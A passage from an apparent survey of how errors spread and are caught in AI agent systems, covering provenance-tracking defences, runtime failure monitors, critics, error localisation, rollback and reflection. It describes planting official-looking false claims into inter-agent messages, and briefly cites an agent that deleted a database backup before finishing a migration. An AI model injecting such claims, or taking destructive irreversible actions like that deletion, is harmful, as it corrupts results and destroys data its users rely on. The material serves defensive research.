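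The third weakness, consensus inertia, means that a group becomes harder to correct as more work builds on an error. If engineers have already written code around a wrong assumption, correcting the assumption does not fix the code. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of faulty work, and one at step 6 after 3.9 rounds. The evidence for this weakness is weaker because the measure counts faulty work produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if late corrections worked perfectly.

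These weaknesses are also a security risk, because anyone who can put text where agents will read it could plant a false claim. In most settings, a false statement inserted plainly into an ordinary message almost never reached the final result, though in one setting it did in 47% of runs. When the statement looked like a legitimate part of the work, it reached the result in 77% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. Agents seem to judge a claim partly by how official it looks.

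Sharing information can also help a group. Dent (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, reports that four agents defeated Minecraft's final dragon by sharing tips, threats and mistakes. They needed 27 hours and died 605 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*. Agents probably discover many false tips quickly in the game, because an agent that follows one fails or dies, whereas a wrong contract date may cause no trouble for months.

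### Keeping track of where a claim came from

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* is a program that checks messages between agents without changing how the agents are connected. It splits every message into single claims and records each claim's source, time and relation to other claims. If confirmed claims imply a new one, the program passes it on. If they contradict it, the program returns the message to its sender for rewriting, along with the conflicting evidence. Depending on the setting, it labels any other claim as unverified or checks it against outside evidence. An unverified claim doesn't become confirmed because several agents repeat it, which addresses the false agreement in the contract example.

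Xie and colleagues tested the defence with planted claims in three frameworks. The table shows averages over all the tests.

| Method | Final result free of the planted claim (%) | Usable and free of it (%) | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32 | 32 | 12,749 |
| Defence, fastest setting | 89 | 88 | 21,227 |
| Defence, balanced setting | 93 | 91 | 30,844 |
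| Defence, strictest setting | 94 | 93 | 57,610 |

Some results were below the averages. In LangGraph, one of the frameworks with a central agent, the strictest setting kept the planted claim out in only 77% of runs when it was disguised one way, and the fastest setting kept it out in only 58% when it was disguised another way. Two existing defences kept the claim out of 76% to 79% of results on average, but mostly by disrupting the work, since at most 16% of their results were both usable and free of the claim.

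When the researchers removed the program's power to block messages, only 3% of results were free of the claim, about the same as with no defence. When the program could block messages but didn't split them into claims, 40% were free of it. The researchers didn't test removing only the record of origins, so its share of the benefit is unknown. The program also had a purpose-built knowledge base to check claims against, and many real tasks have nothing comparable.

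The confirmed claims are also a kind of shared memory. If the program confirms a false claim by mistake, it will pass on every message that repeats it and send back every message that contradicts it, including any correction.

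## Detecting an error and undoing it before it spreads

A monitor checks a system while it runs and raises an alarm when something seems wrong. The alarm may stop the system, call a person or start a repair. In the two-state model, a system that goes off course with probability 0.01 per step and never returns has a long-run share of off-course steps of 100%. If a monitor puts the system back on course with probability 0.1 per step, that share falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.1), or about 9%.

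Such a monitor takes ten steps on average to detect an error, so it helps only if the error is still reversible by then. Suppose that at each step an error has a 5% chance of becoming irreversible and a 10% chance of being corrected. One error in three will then become irreversible. If the chance of correction rises to 50% per step, only one in eleven will.

A monitor also needs evidence unaffected by the error. The second Gemini instance that reviewed the Pokémon player's work was a poor monitor in this respect, because it read the same false notes as the player.

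False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. A monitor that wrongly interrupts 2% of steps will interrupt 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%, of sound 100-step runs at least once. To leave 95% of those runs uninterrupted, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step.

### Failure detectors for robots

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector that combines two warning signs. One is an unfamiliar observation. To detect it, FIPER compares the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to imitate the first on observations from successful runs. Their outputs diverge when an observation is unfamiliar.

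The second sign is disagreement among the policy's proposals. FIPER samples many action chunks for the same observation and measures their entropy, which is high when they scatter over many different movements instead of forming clear groups. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two tight groups of proposals far apart, which gives a high variance even though both options are good. The entropy stays fairly low in that case.

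FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Because of the window, a single odd frame rarely matters. FIPER sets the thresholds by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses scores from past successful runs to limit how often a new successful run will cause an alarm. Setting them took 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and no failed runs.

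Römer and colleagues tested the detector on three simulated and two real tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They changed objects and starting positions to provoke failures. The table gives averages over the five tasks for different alarm rules.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught (%) | Successful runs flagged (%) | Time of alarm (% of maximum run length) |
|---|---|---|---|
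| Both scores, sensitive threshold | 91 | 35 | 30 |
| Both scores, cautious threshold | 72 | 16 | 47 |
| Either score, sensitive threshold | 100 | 95 | 2 |

The first rule leaves most of the run available for a repair, but if one run in ten fails, fewer than a quarter of its alarms will be genuine. The researchers aimed for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. The cautious threshold probably missed that target because its guarantee covers only successful runs under the original conditions, while the tests also included successful runs under changed conditions. The sensitive threshold has no such guarantee, and neither threshold guarantees that the detector will catch failures.

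*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that follow written instructions. The detector is a small network that takes as input the policy's internal features, the numbers in its last layer just before it produces an action. It learns from successful and failed runs on some tasks, then has to recognise failures on others. This can work if failed runs produce similar features whatever the task.

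The usual measure for such detectors is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, SAFE reached 78% and the best alternative reached 74%. On unfamiliar tasks with a real arm, no detector exceeded 64%. The paper suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. Reading the features took less than a millisecond, whereas sampling ten actions instead of one slowed two of the policies by factors of 1.5 and 2.2.

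SAFE could detect failures early in the run, potentially before the moment of failure that people had marked in the recordings. In several examples, however, the alarm came only after the robot had missed its grasp or the object had slipped out of the gripper. The robot can still pick up a dropped block at that point, but a dropped glass may already be broken. The alarm thresholds came from familiar tasks, and on three of five benchmarks the false-alarm rate on new tasks was higher than intended.

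Detection rates can overstate how well a detector works if failed runs last longer than successful ones. In one of SAFE's simulators, a run ended as soon as the robot succeeded, so a detector that only counted time would have scored perfectly. The evaluation therefore compared all runs of a task at the same length. Römer and colleagues found a related problem with detectors that add up their scores over the whole run. These detectors recognised failures mainly by their length, so they caught them late.

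Both detectors depend on the policy's inputs. In Malili's simulations, a false position reading gave the policy the same inputs it would have received if the object were somewhere else. The scene would look familiar and the policy could confidently reach for the wrong spot, so FIPER would probably not raise an alarm until the gripper missed.

### Alarms during an agent's run

A monitor can read the text, tool calls and results that a language-model agent produces. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor only on healthy runs. It predicts measurements of the next step, such as its duration, its tool errors and a numerical summary of its text. It adds up small deviations from these predictions and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. This takes under a millisecond per step.

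Dubey's monitor needs several steps to gather evidence, and many failures end sooner. On a collection of other researchers' agent runs, it caught 51% of the failures that lasted at least nine steps after the error began, but only 7% of all failures lasted that long. It caught none of those that lasted three steps or fewer, which made up 61% of the total.

The monitor also needs to be calibrated to each agent's normal behavior. After calibration on one model, it raised false alarms in 75% of another model's healthy runs and distinguished failed runs from healthy ones no better than chance. Recalibration on the second model raised its ROC-AUC to 88.5%. Dubey injected most of the failures in the study. On failures that arose naturally, the monitor's ROC-AUC was at or below chance without recalibration.

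A simple fixed check did better than the statistical monitor. It recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the tool results and confirms that the agent made every required call. On the same runs, it caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. What the agent writes doesn't change the tool results, so the check can use them to expose a made-up figure. It would still miss a wrong tool result, so Dubey added a check of whether each result has a form that the tool can return. This second check caught 46% of injected corruptions, almost always within one step, and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs. Such checks require designers to know in advance what a correct run must contain, which is easier for an expense report than for a research plan.

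*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on partial records of agents' runs. The methods' ROC-AUC, averaged over four points in the run, ranged from 53% to 82% on coding tasks and from 54% to 65% on tasks such as customer service. How well early warning works therefore depends heavily on the kind of task, even when the methods are similar.

### Alarms that ruin good runs

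An accurate failure predictor can still make an agent perform worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic model to predict at each step whether the run would fail. Its ROC-AUC on new tasks was 94%. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or carried out the action and added a warning to the context.

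The table gives success rates in per cent on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The last two columns are upper limits that no real system reached. One is the success rate if the system undid actions only in runs that would otherwise fail, and the other is the rate if it always picked the better of two complete runs.

| Agent's model | No critic | Undo last action | Add warning | Undo, perfect prediction | Better of two runs |
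|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 55 | 50 | 65 | 68 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 75 | 77 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64 | 38 | 37 | 68 | 75 |

To explain these losses, let p be the share of runs that fail without the critic, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

so intervention helps only if p > d/(r + d). With r = 50% and d = 10%, it helps an agent that fails more than about 17% of the time. In a pilot on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which gives a threshold of 82%. Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the pilot tasks, so the rule predicted a small gain. In the full test, its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% at best. Few people would use an agent that fails often enough to benefit from this critic.

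Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's reaction to interruptions matters more than the critic's accuracy. The upper bounds, which assume perfect prediction, support this only in part. Undoing actions would have rescued just 11% to 18% of failed runs, so the repair itself was weak. But perfect prediction would also have raised MiniMax-M2.1's score to 68% instead of lowering it to 38%. Unnecessary interventions lowered that model's score by about 30 points, so a more accurate critic would have helped it a great deal.

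Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. After a single rollback, an agent often abandoned a correct answer and started an unnecessary search, which triggered more interventions. Vasudev and colleagues recommend not intervening in the first steps and running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate p, r and d before using any critic.

The 94% may also overstate how well the critic recognised errors. Its training labels were the final outcomes of whole runs, so it could have learned partly to recognise hard questions, and a question's difficulty is no reason to undo the last step. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) finds that a high ROC-AUC for coding agents can come from the difficulty of the task, the ability of the model or chance. It recommends comparing successful and failed runs of the same task, and judging an alarm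 by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

Some systems restart an unpromising run from the beginning. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes one that reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% with a 5% false-positive rate. Restarting doesn't require finding the error, but it discards all the correct work in the run.

### Finding the first decisive error

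If an agent misread the task thirty steps ago, undoing its last action won't help. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls an error decisive if the failed run would have succeeded with that one action corrected, everything before it unchanged and everything after it done properly. A repair should target the earliest decisive error. Since nobody observes the corrected run, human annotators have to judge what would have happened.

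Failed runs contain many other errors. In a sample of 50, Qi and colleagues' annotators found 381, or almost eight per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't decisive. Another 7% were never repaired but did no harm, such as a miscount of search results that no later step used. A monitor that intervened at every visible error would often interrupt an agent that was about to fix the error itself.

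In 2025, Zhu and colleagues published AgentErrorBench, which provides human labels for 200 failed runs from ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop. Qi and colleagues added 486 runs from customer service and coding. Their system, TrajDebug, uses a language model to look for contradictions. The model must quote both the mistaken statement and the instruction or observation it conflicts with. TrajDebug then groups repeats of the same error, sets aside errors that the agent repaired with little effort or that had no effect, and has the model choose among the rest.

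The table compares TrajDebug with a single prompt to the same model. A prediction counts as correct only if it names the exact step.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Single prompt (%) | TrajDebug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrorBench: ALFWorld | 60 | 9 | 26 |
| AgentErrorBench: GAIA | 29 | 33 | 39 |
| AgentErrorBench: WebShop | 52 | 18 | 26 |
| Customer service | 29 | 43 | 53 |
| Coding (SWE-Bench Pro) | 120 | 17 | 24 |

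With two further sets of runs included, TrajDebug averaged 34.1%, compared with 31.3% for the best single prompt to any of seven models. Part of the difficulty on coding tasks may come from the labels, since annotator agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for coding and 0.91 for customer service. The strict scoring also matters, because a prediction one step early would often be good enough for a rollback.

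*Error Trace Regression* (ICML 2026) uses each step's position and how unusual the step is compared with healthy runs to estimate where a run became likely to fail. Its sensitivity, the share of root-cause steps it flags, was 0.81, compared with 0.47 for a method based on the probability of each step's text. It also reduced the typical distance between the estimated and true steps by 4.1 steps. Sensitivity doesn't fall when a method also flags harmless steps, so 0.81 isn't comparable with TrajDebug's 34.1%.

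Other studies classify the causes of failure without locating the exact step. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, at the same conference) sorted about 10,000 runs into failures of planning and action, of monitoring, and of judging the outcome. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assign failures in more than 3,100 runs to seven causes. It found that planning errors often arise early and become hard to undo as later steps build on them. On 40 runs, the model's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84, higher than the 0.61 between two human experts. The model may share that annotator's labelling habits, so the higher figure doesn't show that it is more reliable than people.

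All these methods analyze the record of a finished run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) distinguishes this kind of failure analysis from the later step of turning a diagnosis into a fix for the current run or future ones. Live monitoring is harder, because the record doesn't yet show whether the agent will repair an error a few steps later.

Qi and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis helps by giving it to an agent that had failed and letting the agent start the same task again. Average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. When the same diagnostic model was simply given the failed run and wrote advice, success reached 87.3%, so TrajDebug's more careful search added less than two points. The test did not include a second attempt without a diagnosis. Some of the gain would probably have occurred anyway, because the agent retried only tasks it had failed.

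### Going back to a checkpoint

Rollback returns a system to a saved state, called a checkpoint, so that it can continue from there. For an agent, the checkpoint has to include both the context and the environment, such as files and databases. Restoring only one creates a mismatch between them, which can itself cause failures.

The checkpoint must also be older than the error. Suppose the software saves a checkpoint every five steps and keeps the last three. If an alarm comes 20 steps after the error, all three checkpoints already contain the error. Keeping more checkpoints solves this but takes more storage, and going further back discards more good work.

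Because finding the exact step is unreliable, Dubey used a simple rule and returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for plain resampling, in which the model gets another random try. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Vasudev and colleagues' rollback was much less effective, possibly because it undid only one action and often responded to false alarms. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

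An agent may repeat its mistake after a rollback unless something changes. In Dubey's most effective version, the agent was told which check had failed but not the correct values. But in the meal-plan experiments described earlier, pointing out a wrong entry helped measurably only when the note included the right value. The results likely differ because rollback removes the wrong answer, so the agent has to work out the answer again from the facts.

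Rollback can't undo changes outside the checkpoint. If an agent has emailed a wrong price to a customer, restoring the agent's files doesn't remove the email from the customer's inbox. The agent may even send the email again, because the restored context has no record of it. A list of external actions therefore has to be kept where rollback won't erase it. Restoring yesterday's copy of a shared database also erases what other people entered today.

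Physical damage is also final. A robot can move its arm back, but the glass it knocked over stays broken. An agent can also destroy what it needs to recover. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, so it had nothing to restore from when the copying failed. Actions like these need a check before they run. A later refund or apology is a new action that may reduce the harm but doesn't restore the earlier state.

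### Reflecting on feedback that is wrong

Some agents respond to failure by writing a reflection on what went wrong and using it in their next attempt. This could make matters worse if the feedback is false, because the agent would look for a mistake it hadn't made. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared such an agent, Reflexion, with a simpler one, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting. Both used tools that sometimes failed. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%).

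These figures are weak evidence against reflection. If the two agents were equally good at recovering, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, even if every fault were independent. The faults counted were explicit errors, such as timeouts and rate limits, which correctly indicated that a call had failed, so the experiment also doesn't test false feedback. Reflexion made 1.8 extra calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for the other agent, so it may have responded to temporary faults with more effort than a retry required.

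In one experiment, Vasudev and colleagues changed what the agent saw when their critic predicted failure. They replaced the standard warning with an explanation of the supposed problem, written by the agent's own model. MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded in 64% of runs without intervention, 37% with the standard warning and 25% with the explanation. Since so many of its interrupted runs would have succeeded, the model must often have been explaining errors that didn't exist. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 57% of runs without intervention, 50% with the standard warning and 54% with the explanation.

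The content of an agent's reflection also seems to matter. *ReflAct* (2025) describes an agent that compares its current state with its goal. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, this agent never failed a task that both comparison agents solved, whereas ReAct's reasoning led to some failures that an agent without reasoning avoided. The comparison included no deliberately false feedback, so it shows only that reasoning is safer when it stays close to the observed state.

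Reflection alone adds no new observation, so an agent that receives a false failure message, like those that led to duplicate writes in AppWorld, can discover the mistake only by checking the database.
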